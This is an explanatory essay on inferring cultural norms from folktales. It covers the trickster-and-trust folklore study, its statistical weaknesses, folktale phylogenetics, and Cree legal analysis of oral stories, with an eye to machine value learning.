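Most of these checks concern things that storytellers mention because they are familiar. A tale about a frozen river is decent evidence of cold winters, but a tale about a thief is much weaker evidence of what the teller thinks of theft. One check came closer to norms. Peoples who, according to ethnographers, believed in a high god had more motifs about punishment, rewards and supernatural beings. This suggests that the catalogue preserves some information about who people thought enforced the rules, though not about what the rules were.

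### Scoring the tricksters

To measure trust, Michalopoulos and Xue looked at what happens to tricksters. They searched the catalogue for words related to "cheat", "deceive" and "trick", and found 281 motifs. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read each motif and choose one of four answers: the character does nothing antisocial, behaves antisocially and succeeds, behaves antisocially and fails or is punished, or behaves antisocially with no stated outcome. About 15 people rated each motif, and Michalopoulos and Xue categorized it by the most common answer. If two answers tied, they counted the motif under both.

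The raters found nothing antisocial in 57 of the motifs. In the other 224, the trickster succeeded in 46 percent and failed in 36 percent, and the raters couldn't tell the outcome in another 46 motifs. One of the clearest failures, which every rater put in the same category, is a motif found among 26 peoples, mostly in Europe and the Middle East. An impostor takes credit for a hero's deeds until a powerful woman from another world arrives, finds the real hero, and punishes or rejects the impostor.

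The score for a people is then:

trickster score = (motifs with a punished trickster − motifs with an unpunished one) / all recorded motifs

The "unpunished" group includes the motifs with no stated outcome. Suppose that an invented society has 80 recorded motifs, 12 of them about tricksters. The trickster fails in five, succeeds in six, and meets an unknown fate in one:

(5 − 7) / 80 = −2.5%

On average across countries, tricksters get away with their tricks slightly more often than not. Togo has the lowest score, at −11.3 percent, and Bahrain the highest, at 4.2 percent.

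A country's score combines the motifs of its ethnic groups, weighted by population. For populations that arrived after 1500, the researchers used the folklore of the countries their ancestors came from. The score for the United States therefore comes largely from stories told in Europe, Africa and elsewhere.

Under this formula, a country can get a fairly high score just by having few trickster stories. Imagine a second society that also has 80 motifs but only one about a trickster, who succeeds. Its score is −1/80, or −1.25 percent, so it counts as stricter than the first society, even though its only trickster goes unpunished and the first society has five motifs in which a trickster is punished.

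The score is also sensitive to gaps in the record. If a collector had recorded one more story for the first society, with a new motif in which a trickster is caught, the society's score would rise from −2.5 to about −1.2 percent. At the extreme, one people in the catalogue, presumably the Yeyi, who have only one recorded motif, has a score of −100 percent.

A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only Berezkin's short descriptions, so each motif has the same category everywhere. If one society ended an episode with everybody condemning the trickster, and a neighbouring society told it as a joke, both would usually get the same score for it.

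### Trust in 104 countries

The World Values Survey and its European counterpart ask people whether most others can be trusted or whether one needs to be careful. Across 104 countries, a trickster score one standard deviation higher went with trust about 0.35 standard deviations higher. In percentage points, the estimate is:

difference in trust ≈ 1.86 × difference in trickster score

A gap in the score the size of the one between Togo and Bahrain would correspond to a difference of about 29 percentage points in the share of people who trust others. The standard error implies a range of roughly 14 to 43 points. Michalopoulos and Xue say the score explains roughly 20 percent of the variation in trust between countries.

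The pattern also appeared in comparisons limited to countries on the same continent, and in a different survey, the Global Preference Survey, which covers 76 countries. But when that survey was used for the within-continent comparison, the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Countries differ in their courts, schools and other ways that could affect trust. To reduce this problem, the researchers studied 6,554 people in the European Social Survey who were born in the country where they lived but whose parents both came from the same foreign country. They compared people interviewed in the same country and survey round, so everyone in a comparison lived under the same institutions. People whose parents came from countries with higher trickster scores were still more trusting, and adjusting for age, sex, health and religion barely changed the estimate.

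This is the study's best evidence that the pattern reflects something families pass on, but it doesn't show that they do so through stories. The survey had no question about the tales people heard as children, and parents from a trusting country could teach trust by example, such as by leaving the door unlocked. The 6,554 people also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the score varies only between their parents' 117 countries of origin. The whole statistical model, including where and when people were interviewed, explains only about 7 percent of the differences in individual trust.

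Michalopoulos and Xue also report that these immigrants' incomes rise with the score. This evidence is weaker because the estimate is statistically significant only after adjusting for personal characteristics.

### Risk and the roles of women

The risk measure works in a similar way. About nine people rated each of 87 motifs that mention challenges or competitions. The character succeeds in 48 percent of them, as when a hero kills a dragon that demands human sacrifices. In 19 percent the character comes to harm, as when a strong man challenges God and is chained to a mountain for eternity.

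In countries whose folklore had relatively more harmful challenges, people were less willing to take risks, and there were fewer patents and new businesses. Of 6,063 second-generation immigrants, 12.7 percent were self-employed. The rate was about two percentage points lower when the folklore score of their parents' country was one percentage point more harmful. In Israel, for example, 21 percent of people with Romanian parents were self-employed, compared with 12 percent of those with Moroccan parents. Successful escapes from danger make up 4.8 percent of Romanian motifs and 1.5 percent of Moroccan ones.

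The researchers link tales of failure to caution. But when they entered the kinds of challenge separately, the estimate for failures was −5.1 with a standard error of 4.9, so the effect could easily be zero. There is clearer evidence that people are more willing to take risks in countries where the heroes of traditional tales succeed more often.

The raters read 1,073 motifs to identify gender stereotypes. They described 33 percent of male characters as violent, dominant or arrogant, compared with 15 percent of female characters, and 30 percent of female characters as submissive, compared with 13 percent of male characters. Michalopoulos and Xue combined several such gaps into a measure of male dominance. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had about six percentage points fewer women in the labour force, and the measure accounted for roughly 14 percent of the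 variation among 174 countries. A separate measure of whether tales make men look cleverer than women had no clear relationship with women's work.

Among the children of immigrants, a one-standard-deviation increase in male dominance in the parents' folklore raised the share of women whose main activity was housework by about three percentage points. It also raised agreement that men should have more right to scarce jobs, but only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. These questions come closer to measuring norms than the trust question, because they are about how men and women *should* behave. They still record personal opinions, which in Bicchieri's account can differ from what people expect their neighbours to approve of.

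### Why automatic word selection failed

Michalopoulos and Xue also tried to let a program find the important themes. They used Lasso, a standard method for choosing a few useful predictors from a large number. It looks for weights that minimise:

squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its size. A word keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty, so most words drop out. The program chose from between 2,820 and 4,848 common words, each standing for a group of related words, along with two dictionaries of psychological and moral terms. It predicted attitudes in fewer than about a hundred countries.

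These are some of the words it chose for trust:

| Candidate words | Global Preference Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| From the 5,000 most common | immediately, resign, pour, account, unfold | satisfy, privacy |
| From the 10,000 most common | pour, resign, taunt, account, footstep | spiritually |
| From the 10,000 most common, adjusting for continent | fictional, outright, scramble, downstairs, account | monthly |

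No word appears in both columns, although both surveys are supposed to measure trust. The selected words also change with the number of candidate words and with the adjustment for continent. "Downstairs" has no obvious connection with trust. Michalopoulos and Xue suggest that "privacy" has a loose one, since it mostly picked up motifs about secrets.

Lasso did better with risk. It selected "poke", a group of words that includes "stab", "push" and "dig", every time and sometimes selected "competition", which fits the later results from human raters. For altruism, it usually selected nothing.

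The failure matters for machine learning because collecting texts and survey answers and letting a program find the connection is the obvious way to learn values from a large corpus. Many of the word groups overlap or rise and fall together, so several different lists can predict the surveys about equally well, and a small change in the data can replace one list with another. Adding more text would not solve this, because what is scarce is communities with known attitudes, and there are only about two hundred countries. A larger model would have the same few examples and even more ways to fit them.

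Word counts also miss the plot. A story in which a cheat is punished can contain nearly the same words as one in which he escapes. For these reasons the researchers turned to human raters, who could follow what happened. The raters' trickster score worked better and predicted trust in both surveys. But the researchers had to decide in advance that tricksters were relevant to trust, so they supplied the most important part of the inference themselves.

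### How much the score would help a learner

Suppose that a learner knows the trickster scores of two countries and has to guess which one is more trusting. If trust and the score follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes their relationship, the chance of guessing correctly depends only on their correlation, r:

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

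If the score explains 20 percent of the variation, r is the square root of 0.20, or about 0.447:

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.464/3.142 ≈ 0.65

So the learner would be right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because the 20 percent figure comes from a model that also includes the number of publications on a country's folklore and the date of the earliest one. If the score were uncorrelated with those two variables, it would contribute about 0.35², or 12 percent, and the learner would be right about 61 percent of the time.

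The surveys limit how well any predictor can do, because their measures of trust have a correlation of only 0.49 in the 63 countries that both cover. By the same formula, they would agree about which of two countries is more trusting only 66 percent of the time. The trickster score therefore predicts one survey's measure of trust almost as well as the other survey does. That is impressive for a score based on old stories, but it also suggests that researchers don't measure trust very well.

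A developer who wanted an agent to respect local norms would need far better odds than two in three. These results are also for countries whose survey answers the researchers used to fit the model. They did not test it on countries left out of the fit, which would be harder and closer to what a learner would face.

### What the correlation could mean

Michalopoulos and Xue consider the possibility that stories about punished tricksters come from distrustful societies, since a community that suffers from a lot of cheating might tell them as warnings. They argue instead that tales reflect the way of life a community has settled into, so frequent punishment should indicate low tolerance for cheating. The surveys support them, because trust is higher on average where the stories punish tricksters more often.

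But the direction of the relationship came from the surveys. A learner with only the tales would have to guess it, and either guess would be reasonable. Bascom's theory wouldn't help, because it fits both.

Stories in which the trickster *succeeds* can also be cautionary tales, warning children that the world is full of cheats and that nobody will protect them. A community that told many such stories could condemn cheating strongly and still have little trust in strangers. It would match Michalopoulos and Xue's finding, with a low trickster score and low trust, without tolerating cheating. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from theirs.

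This is partly because trust is what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, not a norm. A person who says that most people can be trusted is describing how she expects others to behave. Two communities can agree completely that cheating is wrong but expect different amounts of it. To test whether tales reveal a norm against cheating, researchers would need to ask whether people think others disapprove of it and would punish it.

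The raters are another weak point. They all lived in the United States, took a median of about 25 seconds per motif and eventually earned 8 cents for each one. The researchers inserted attention checks, such as a passage that told readers which answer to select, and reassigned the work of anyone who missed one. These checks guard against carelessness but not against a shared cultural bias. Such a bias matters more for judging whether a trickster's conduct is antisocial, which depends on the community, than for judging whether he escapes, which is mostly a matter of fact. The instructions covered absurd and obscene behaviour as well as deception, and the Ashanti audience that laughed at a sick man during storytelling might have classified some of that behaviour differently.

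Michalopoulos and Xue avoided this problem in their work on gender by not asking whether characters behaved well or badly, because the answers would depend on the rater's own values. That is a good reason, but it applies to the trickster question too. They suggest studying how raters' backgrounds affect their answers, and people from the communities that told the tales would be the natural group to start with.

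Finally, the score may reflect something broader than attitudes to cheating, and a learner that used it might be detecting prosperity. The same kind of model explains about 20 percent of the variation in trust and 38 percent of the variation in income per person, though the income figure covers a larger set of countries. People in rich countries tend to be more trusting, and those countries also tend to have more folklorists. The researchers adjust for uneven collecting, but their comparison of trust between countries does not adjust for income, although one could argue that it shouldn't, since trust may help make countries rich.

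### Neighbours and accidental patterns

The statistics treat each country as a separate piece of evidence. This is only partly true, because neighbouring countries often share languages, religions, ancestors and stories. Denmark and the Netherlands both have high trickster scores, while Togo and its neighbour Burkina Faso both have low ones. Haiti also has a low score, but its folklore data probably come mainly from African peoples, since the method assigns migrants the tales of their ancestors' homelands. In Berezkin's catalogue, 57 percent of peoples belong to the same language family as their nearest neighbour. Some shared tales may also be so old that related peoples inherited them from common ancestors.

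The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that this problem undermines much of the research on historical persistence, which tries to explain present-day differences between places by their distant past. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks to 25 well-known studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how easily false results arise. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two values, one "historical" and one "modern". The two were unrelated, but each varied smoothly, so nearby towns had similar values. A standard test should find a significant relationship between such unrelated values about 5 percent of the time, but it found one in 38 percent of the simulations, because two smooth maps often slope the same way by chance.

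They then re-examined one result from each of 30 studies, including the relationship between tricksters and trust. The original method was too lenient here as well. When they replaced the trickster scores with random but similarly smooth maps, about 16 percent of the maps looked significant instead of the expected 5 percent.

Under their own stricter method, which removes broad geographical trends and treats the world as a few large regions, most of the 30 results were no longer significant. The trickster result was one of two that stayed significant at the 5 percent level. Its p-value was 0.03, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear about 3 percent of the time if tricksters and trust were unrelated. In another test, they replaced the trust figures with artificial ones that combined a geographical trend with smooth random variation. About 10 percent of these produced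 a relationship at least as strong as the real one, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard.

The relationship between tricksters and trust has therefore held up better than most findings of its kind, although the evidence is weaker than the original figures suggest. Conley and Kelly tested only this result from the folklore study, using 101 countries, so their work does not directly support the findings on risk and gender. A more careful standard error also does not show whether stories influence attitudes, attitudes influence stories, or something else influences both.

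### Language models as raters

Current language models can follow a plot, which makes them an obvious replacement for both the word counts and the crowd workers. *Ethnographic Records, Folklore, and AI* (Michalopoulos, 2025) proposed a method for using them to extract cultural information from motifs. Rating the 281 trickster motifs took about 4,200 human judgements, which would have cost $340 to $550 at the rates the researchers paid. A model can do this for much less, so researchers could test many definitions of a punished trickster instead of settling on one.

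However, ratings that are easy to produce bring back some of the trouble with Lasso. A researcher who tries a hundred questions on the same hundred countries will find several that predict trust by chance. The simplest protection would be to choose the question using some regions of the world and test it on others. It would also help to hide the names of the peoples from the model, which may already associate Danes with being trusting, and this could influence its ratings.

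A model would not automatically remove the American perspective either, since most of the models Eriksson and colleagues tested leaned toward it by default. A model that agreed with the original raters about which tricks were antisocial might only have learned the same assumptions.

Models would help more if researchers gave them complete local tales instead of Berezkin's summaries. The complete tales would show whether peoples who share a trickster motif tell it differently, which the current score can't show.

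## Folktale phylogenetics: how old tales are and whose they are

Two peoples who tell the same tale may both have inherited it from common ancestors, or one may have heard it from the other. A similar question arises in biology when two species share a trait, and some researchers now apply biologists' methods to folktales. A learner needs the answer because it affects how much evidence a collection of tales contains and whether a community's version of a tale reveals anything about that community in particular.

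A phylogeny is a family tree, which biologists build for species and linguists build for languages. Danish and Swedish are close together on the language tree because they share a fairly recent ancestor, while Danish and Hindi are much more distantly related. Researchers can mark on such a tree which peoples tell a tale and check whether the pattern looks like inheritance.

### Why related peoples provide less evidence

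Suppose that ten Slavic-speaking peoples all tell a certain tale and all have a certain norm, and that ten Romance-speaking peoples have neither. (The example is invented.) If the 20 peoples were independent of one another, the probability of such a perfect match by chance would be tiny:

1 / C(20, 10) = 1 / 184,756

C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose which ten peoples tell the tale. But the ancestors of all the Slavic speakers may have picked up the tale and the norm separately, then passed both on to the ten peoples descended from them. In that case the match comes from one coincidence and is very weak evidence that the two are connected. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. It also affects the correlation between tricksters and trust.

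A tree helps because researchers can count the changes along its branches instead of counting peoples. In this example there is only one change in the tale and one in the norm. But peoples also borrow from their neighbours, who are often their relatives too. Bortolini, Pagani and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring patterns of folktale diffusion using genomic data*, compared 596 tales with the genomes of 33 populations, mostly in Eurasia. Genetic and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers concluded that the two could not be separated across whole continents. In the model that best fitted their data, tales spread between neighbours but crossed language boundaries less easily. They also identified 15 tales that migrating people probably carried.

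### Testing 275 tales for inheritance

In *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016) limited their study to the Indo-European language family, which includes most of the languages of Europe, Iran and northern India. They took 275 "tales of magic" from the ATU index and recorded which of them the index listed for each of 50 peoples. They then used existing language trees to represent how the peoples were related.

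For each tale they calculated a statistic called D:

D = (observed changes − changes expected from inheritance) / (changes expected at random − changes expected from inheritance)

A change is a point on the tree where a people gained or lost the tale. The number of changes expected from inheritance comes from simulations of Brownian evolution, in which a trait drifts slowly and without direction as it passes from ancestors to descendants. The number expected at random comes from shuffling the tale among the peoples. Simple inheritance would produce a D near 0, while a D near 1 means that the tale's distribution is unrelated to the tree. A D below 0 means that related peoples are more alike than expected from inheritance, and a D above 1 means that the tale is more scattered than expected by chance.

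A simplified example has eight peoples in two branches of four, and each branch consists of two pairs of close relatives. Four of the eight peoples tell a tale. If the four tellers are placed at random, explaining the pattern takes about 3.1 changes on average. Assume that the inheritance simulations give an average of 2:

| Peoples who tell the tale | Fewest changes needed | D |
|---|---|---|
| All four in one branch | 1 | (1 − 2) / (3.1 − 2) ≈ −0.9 |
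| One pair in each branch | 2 | (2 − 2) / (3.1 − 2) = 0 |
| One people from every pair | 4 | (4 − 2) / (3.1 − 2) ≈ 1.8 |

There are 70 ways to place four tellers among eight peoples, and only two fill a whole branch, so chance alone would produce the first pattern about 3 percent of the time. Graça da Silva and Tehrani ran the same kind of test with 1,000 simulations per tale and found that 100 of the 275 tales clustered on the tree more than chance would predict. At the 5 percent level they used, about 14 tales would have passed by chance even if none followed the tree, so most of the 100 results are probably real.

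### Descent or proximity

Danes and Swedes are neighbours as well as linguistic relatives, so D can't show whether a tale they share came from their ancestors or travelled between them later. To separate these explanations, the researchers fitted a second model to the 100 tales. In outline, it is:

log-odds of telling the tale = β + λ × (tellers among linguistic relatives) + θ × (tellers among geographic neighbours)

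Here β reflects how common the tale is overall, λ measures the influence of descent, and θ measures the influence of proximity. The researchers counted two peoples as relatives if their languages belonged to the same subfamily, such as Germanic or Romance, and as neighbours if they lived within 1,000 km of each other. There were 110 pairs of peoples who were both, 224 who were only relatives, and 265 who were only neighbours. Because many pairs were only one or the other, the researchers could estimate λ and θ separately.

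The full results for the 100 tales were:

| | Neighbours more likely to share the tale | Neighbours less likely to share it | Neighbours make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives more likely to share it | 25 | 48 | 8 |
| Relatives less likely to share it | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Relatives make no difference | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Descent mattered more than proximity for 76 tales, a little over a quarter of the original 275. The researchers point out that borrowing could easily have been more important for the 175 tales that failed the first test.

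The middle column is surprising. For 56 tales, a people was *less* likely to tell the tale if its neighbours told it, once the model had accounted for language. Graça da Silva and Tehrani suggest that societies may have rejected these stories when they heard them from neighbours. If so, these tales would be worth a learner's attention, because a community's refusal of a story could reveal something about its tastes or norms. But a tale's absence from the index may only be a gap in the record, and folklorists who shared a language may have tended to look for the same tales.

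### The Smith and the Devil

The researchers then estimated which tales the peoples' ancestors had told. They started with the peoples who tell a tale today, estimated how often peoples gain or lose tales, and worked backwards to the probability that each ancestral group told it. Because linguists are unsure exactly how the languages branched, they repeated this on 1,000 possible trees and combined the results:

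support = average probability that the ancestral group told the tale × share of trees that include the group

The earliest ancestor, the speakers of Proto-Indo-European, had a share of only 77 percent, so a tale would need an average probability of at least about 0.91 (0.70 / 0.77) to reach the 70 percent support that the researchers considered secure.

No tale managed this. Fifty of the 76 tales had more than 50 percent support in the ancestor of at least one major subfamily, such as Germanic, but only four did in Proto-Indo-European. The researchers tested those four again with a Bayesian method that handles uncertainty about the tree and about the rates of change together:

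| Tale | Probability that Proto-Indo-European speakers told it | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| ATU 330, *The Smith and the Devil* | 87% | 3.59 |
| ATU 554, *The Grateful Animals* | 50% | 1.91 |
| ATU 328, the *Jack and the Beanstalk* type | 39% | 0.69 |
| ATU 402, *The Animal Bride* | 50% | 0.35 |

A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two assumptions, here that Proto-Indo-European speakers told the tale and that they didn't. The paper treats even values below 1 as weak support for the tale's presence, so its figures are probably on a common logarithmic scale, twice the natural logarithm of the ratio. On that scale, 3.59 means the data are about six times as likely (e^(3.59/2)) if they told the tale than if they didn't. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence, especially since ATU 330 was the best of 76 candidates.

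In ATU 330, a blacksmith promises his soul to the Devil or another evil being in exchange for the power to weld any materials together. He uses this power to stick the villain to something immovable, such as a tree, and gets out of the bargain. The researchers argue that a Bronze Age origin is plausible because the speakers of Proto-Indo-European probably had a word for metal. A Bronze Age origin also fits the theory that these speakers were herders who spread out from the steppe north of the Black Sea 5,000 to 6,000 years ago. A rival theory places them among farmers in Anatolia 8,000 to 9,000 years ago, before people worked metal. But in some versions of that theory, the language family split late enough to overlap with the earliest smelting.

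If the date is right, people have told this story for about five thousand years, but it is hard to know what they thought of it. The smith makes a bargain, takes what he was offered and then breaks his promise. The first tellers may have admired him, or they may have believed that nobody owes honesty to a demon. The villain is the Devil in some versions, and Death or a jinn in others. Bronze Age tellers cannot have had the Christian Devil in mind, so at least this character must have changed, and who the villain is has a large effect on the tale's morality.

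### Doubts about the age of the tales

Most folklorists since the Grimms have thought that written fairy tales came from oral ones. Graça da Silva and Tehrani cite the literary scholar Ruth Bottigheimer for the opposite view, that many well-known fairy tales are fairly recent literary inventions. On this view, there is little evidence that oral versions came first, and people could hardly have passed such stories down intact for so many generations without written texts. Graça da Silva and Tehrani reply that their results contradict this. For example, *Beauty and the Beast* and *Rumpelstiltskin* first appeared in writing in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but the reconstruction traces them to ancestral groups that lived 2,500 to 6,000 years ago.

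This reply is good but not conclusive. A printed tale can also spread more easily between related languages, for instance because many readers of one can read the other, so a tale from a recent book could look like an old inheritance. The method cannot detect this, because it uses only each tale's present distribution. Old texts are a better check, and the researchers note that Greek, Roman, Germanic and Celtic mythology contains parallels to many of the tales they reconstructed.

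A correspondent in Language Hat's *Ancient Indo-European Folktales?* complained that the study made no comparison with Finnish or Hungarian. Finns and Hungarians speak non-Indo-European languages but live among speakers of Indo-European ones. If they tell the supposedly inherited tales as often as their neighbours do, inheritance becomes a less convincing explanation. This worry has some support. Bortolini and colleagues found that Hungarian tales resemble those of the rest of Europe, while the Hungarian language and part of Hungarians' ancestry appear to come from the Urals.

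Other critics objected to the ATU index's uneven coverage. *Studying folktale diffusion needs unbiased dataset*, a 2017 letter by d'Huy, Le Quellec and colleagues, including Berezkin and Uther, challenged Bortolini's study partly for this reason. In *Reply to d'Huy et al*, Bortolini's team answered that their paper had already dealt with most of the criticisms and that others rested on misunderstandings. The complaint about coverage also applies to the 2016 study, though probably less strongly, since most of the 50 peoples are European.

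### How much of a tale belongs to one people

*The Kind and the Unkind Girls* was one of the tales that showed no sign of descent in the 2016 study, which recorded only whether a people told each tale. Ross, Greenhill and Atkinson had already examined it much more closely in *Population structure and cultural geography of a folktale in Europe* (2013). They compared 700 variants from 31 European populations, distinguished by language and ethnicity, and found that geographic distance and population boundaries each had a separate effect on how the tellings differed.

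Lee (2013) reports in *Humans Swap DNA More Readily Than They Swap Stories* that about 9 percent of the variation between versions of the tale lay between populations, compared with less than 1 percent for genes in Europe. Versions told 10 km apart in different populations, such as French and German, differed about as much as versions told 100 km apart within one population. The biologist Mark Pagel, who was not involved in the study, told Lee that cultural groups strongly limit the flow of information, which allows them to develop very local traditions and norms.

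Nine percent is a lot compared with genes, but it isn't much for a learner. The other 91 percent of the variation lies between tellings from the same population, so a single version is poor evidence of how a people usually tells the tale. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many versions a learner would need:

reliability = (n × 0.09) / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.09)

Here n is the number of independent versions from each population, and a reliability of 1 would mean that differences between the populations' averages are entirely real. One version per population gives a reliability of 0.09, and ten give 0.50. The 700 variants, about 23 per population, give 0.69. Reaching 0.90 would take 91 versions of this one tale from each population, far more than most communities outside Europe are likely to have on record.

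Much of the variation also has little to do with norms. The girls meet a witch by a river, at the bottom of a well or in a cave, and in some versions they meet three old men or the Virgin Mary instead. Business Insider's *Amazing Folk Tale Map Reveals The Deep Links Between Cultures* reports that the researchers coded 393 such features. A program trained on them might learn to guess accurately where a version came from without learning anything about how people there expected girls to behave. The 9 percent figure covers all the features, so the share could be higher or lower for those that matter most, such as what the good girl does to earn her reward.

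### John the Bear in the Andes

Almost all of this evidence comes from Europe and Asia. In *How oral traditions develop*, Urban (2025) tried similar methods on a story from the Andes and called the result "a cautionary tale". In the story, a bear abducts a young woman, and she gives birth to a son, Juan Oso or "John the Bear". Mother and son usually escape to a village, where the boy is too strong and violent to fit in. A priest takes charge of him and sends him on dangerous errands, hoping he will die. In many versions he survives, and in some he finds a place among people.

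The Spanish brought the story to South America, and a chronicler recorded a version in Ecuador before 1586. This gives the case an advantage over the Indo-European tales, because the differences among the Andean versions can be at most about 500 years old, provided that only one version arrived. Urban compared 41 versions from speakers of Quechuan languages, coded 126 ways in which the plots differed, and tested three possible explanations:

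| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearby communities tell it similarly | Location explained 7.6% of the variation (p = 0.01), or 23% with a different coding, but that result was not significant (p = 0.19) |
| The story changed along with the language | No significant relationship with 25 differences between Quechuan varieties (p = 0.33, or 0.53 after allowing for distance) |
| Versions descend from one another like branches of a tree | Scores of 0.33 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 is a perfect tree |

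Only four plot elements clustered clearly in one area, around Cuzco in southern Peru. They were a magic password that opens the bear's cave, the birth of more than one child, a trap for the bear, and a vessel of boiling water used as the trap. Elsewhere, two versions from the same village, Ajia, differed almost as much as any two in the collection.

Urban explains this by noting that Andean storytellers combine and rearrange stories, sometimes on the spot, to comment on events around them. The boiling water comes from another Andean story, in which a condor disguised as a gentleman courts a girl. Both stories can be about the dangers of marriage, and joining them brings out that meaning. (Andean women sometimes call their husbands "bear", jokingly or not.) The password seems to come from *Ali Baba and the Forty Thieves*, and it emphasizes that the bear is a kind of thief. In many southern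 versions a hummingbird tells the bear that the woman has fled, but in one the hummingbird warns the woman that the bear is coming.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Urban acknowledges. It covers only 41 versions, and many of the plot elements occur in only one. The largest source gives only Spanish summaries. The test for language was unlikely to find much, because the Quechuan languages began to diverge about 1,500 years ago, roughly a thousand years before the story arrived. The tree-likeness scores are also similar to the average of 0.3 that Tehrani had interpreted as fairly tree-like for *Little Red Riding Hood*, although Urban warns against comparing such scores between datasets.

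The Andean results do not refute the 2016 study, because Urban compared how people told one story, not which peoples told it. The basic plot of *Juan Oso* crossed an ocean and lasted for centuries while storytellers changed nearly everything else. If this is typical, a learner will have trouble identifying a community's own values from a tale, because the stable part is shared across much of a continent and the distinctive part may come from a single telling by one storyteller. Recording several storytellers in each community would help to distinguish local tradition from personal variation.

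### Old plots and newer lessons

The meaning of *Juan Oso* changed along with its details. In European versions the hero fights a demon to free princesses from the underworld. In the Andes he fights a *condenado*, an undead creature from local belief, and the priest who tries to get rid of the boy is also a rich landowner. Urban cites the anthropologist Catherine Allen's reading of the boy as an image of Indigenous people, who had to adapt to a European-dominated society. The story could not have had that meaning in medieval Spain, so the plot is older than this lesson.

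*Little Red Riding Hood* shows the same thing with better statistics. Tehrani (2013), in *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood*, compared 58 tales from 33 populations on 72 features of the plot. Some were versions of *Little Red Riding Hood* (ATU 333), some were versions of *The Wolf and the Kids* (ATU 123), and others were hard to classify. The analysis put the following five in the same family, with a probability of 87 percent. The lessons in the last column are only plausible readings and do not come from Tehrani:

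| Version | What happens to the girl | A lesson that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Latin poem from Liège, eleventh century | A wolf takes her to its lair in her red baptism tunic, but she tames its cubs and escapes | Faith protects the innocent |
| *The Story of Grandmother*, oral | She sees through the disguise, asks to go out to the toilet and runs away | Keep your wits about you |
| Charles Perrault, 1697 | The wolf eats her | Don't trust charming strangers |
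| The Grimms, nineteenth century | She comes out of the wolf's belly alive | Do as your mother says |
| *Catterinella*, oral | She eats the cakes meant for a relative and replaces them with donkey dung, and the relative eats her | Don't cheat your family |

In *The Story of Grandmother*, a girl saves her life by lying to a monster, but in *Catterinella*, a girl dies because she deceives her aunt or uncle. A learner that averaged the whole family of tales would find no clear lesson about deception, and one that had only a single version could learn either that deception is rewarded or that it is punished.

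Tehrani also estimated which features were present in the common ancestor of *Little Red Riding Hood* and *The Wolf and the Kids*. The probability was close to zero for both the rescue by a passer-by and the excuse about the toilet. These endings, which largely determine the lesson, appear to be later additions to an older plot about a predator that pretends to be a relative. So when researchers date a tale, they date the parts that its versions share, and its moral may be among the parts that changed. The same limit applies to bolder claims about age. *Worldwide patterns in mythology echo the human expansion out of Africa* links the distribution of Berezkin's motifs to migrations at least 38,000 years ago, but the morals of stories that use those motifs could have changed many times since.

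The tree is more useful for finding out whose story a text is. Most of the African tales in Tehrani's sample grouped with *The Wolf and the Kids*, but one from the Ibo of Nigeria grouped with the European versions of *Little Red Riding Hood*. This result supported the collector's belief that the Ibo tale was an oral translation of the Western one. A learner could therefore give that text less weight as evidence of Ibo norms.

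Tehrani also proposed using folktale phylogenetics to test whether communities change different tales in consistent ways and whether those changes correlate with their politics, religion or environment. This approach is promising for value learning because it would focus on what people changed instead of what they inherited. If a community gave several borrowed tales a new ending in which the disobedient child dies, that would be much better evidence of a norm than one such tale. But the learner would need versions of each tale from several tellers, since even around Cuzco, where the boiling-water trap was most common, some storytellers left it out.

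## Indigenous law drawn from oral stories

Comparing several tellers' versions of a tale can show which parts are local, and a researcher can also ask the community what the tale means. The Canadian legal scholars Val Napoleon and Hadley Friedland do this as part of their method. They analyse a community's stories the way law students analyse court cases, combine the results into a statement of legal principles, and ask elders and other members to correct it. Few attempts to learn the norms a community actually follows from its stories have had such a good independent check.

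In *An Inside Job*, Napoleon and Friedland (2016) argue that some stories work as legal precedents. Most Indigenous societies had no central government to keep records, so people needed another way to remember how earlier disputes had ended. They don't claim that every story contains law, or that these laws survived colonisation undamaged. They want to describe these legal traditions and help communities rebuild them. Rebuilding a tradition differs from value learning because a principle that a community decides to revive may not yet be an operative norm.

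### Reading a story as a court case

The scholars applied the method most widely in the Accessing Justice and Reconciliation Project, which ran from 2012 to 2014 and involved seven communities from six legal traditions, including the Cree, Mi'kmaq and Coast Salish. Friedland and Napoleon (2015), in *Gathering the Threads*, explain that the student researchers began by asking how the group responds to harm and conflict among its own members. Each student then analysed 20 to 40 stories related to that question. The legal scholar John Borrows had already retold single stories as cases, but Friedland and Napoleon use many because nobody would expect to learn an area of Canadian law from one judgment.

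Several of the Cree stories are about a wetiko (also spelled windigo). According to the University of Alberta's description of a later book by Friedland, people most commonly understood wetikos as cannibals. Some stories portray them as giants or monsters, and others as ordinary people made dangerous by a spiritual sickness. Friedland treats "wetiko" as a legal category for a very harmful or dangerous person.

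One of these stories is *Mistacayawis*. The summary that Friedland (2012), in *Cree Legal Summary*, gives of it would fit the students' form roughly like this:

| Part of the analysis | What the student looks for | *Mistacayawis* |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The main human problem, written as a question | What should people do about a relative who is dangerous and can't be cured? |
| Facts | Only the facts that matter to this problem | A woman has become an incurable wetiko, and her youngest brother is her only surviving relative |
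| Decision | The decision or action that resolves the problem | The brother kills her by chopping off her finger |
| Reason | The stated reason, or one the reader can infer | To stop her from causing more harm |
| Bracket | Anything to set aside for now | Why losing a finger kills a wetiko |

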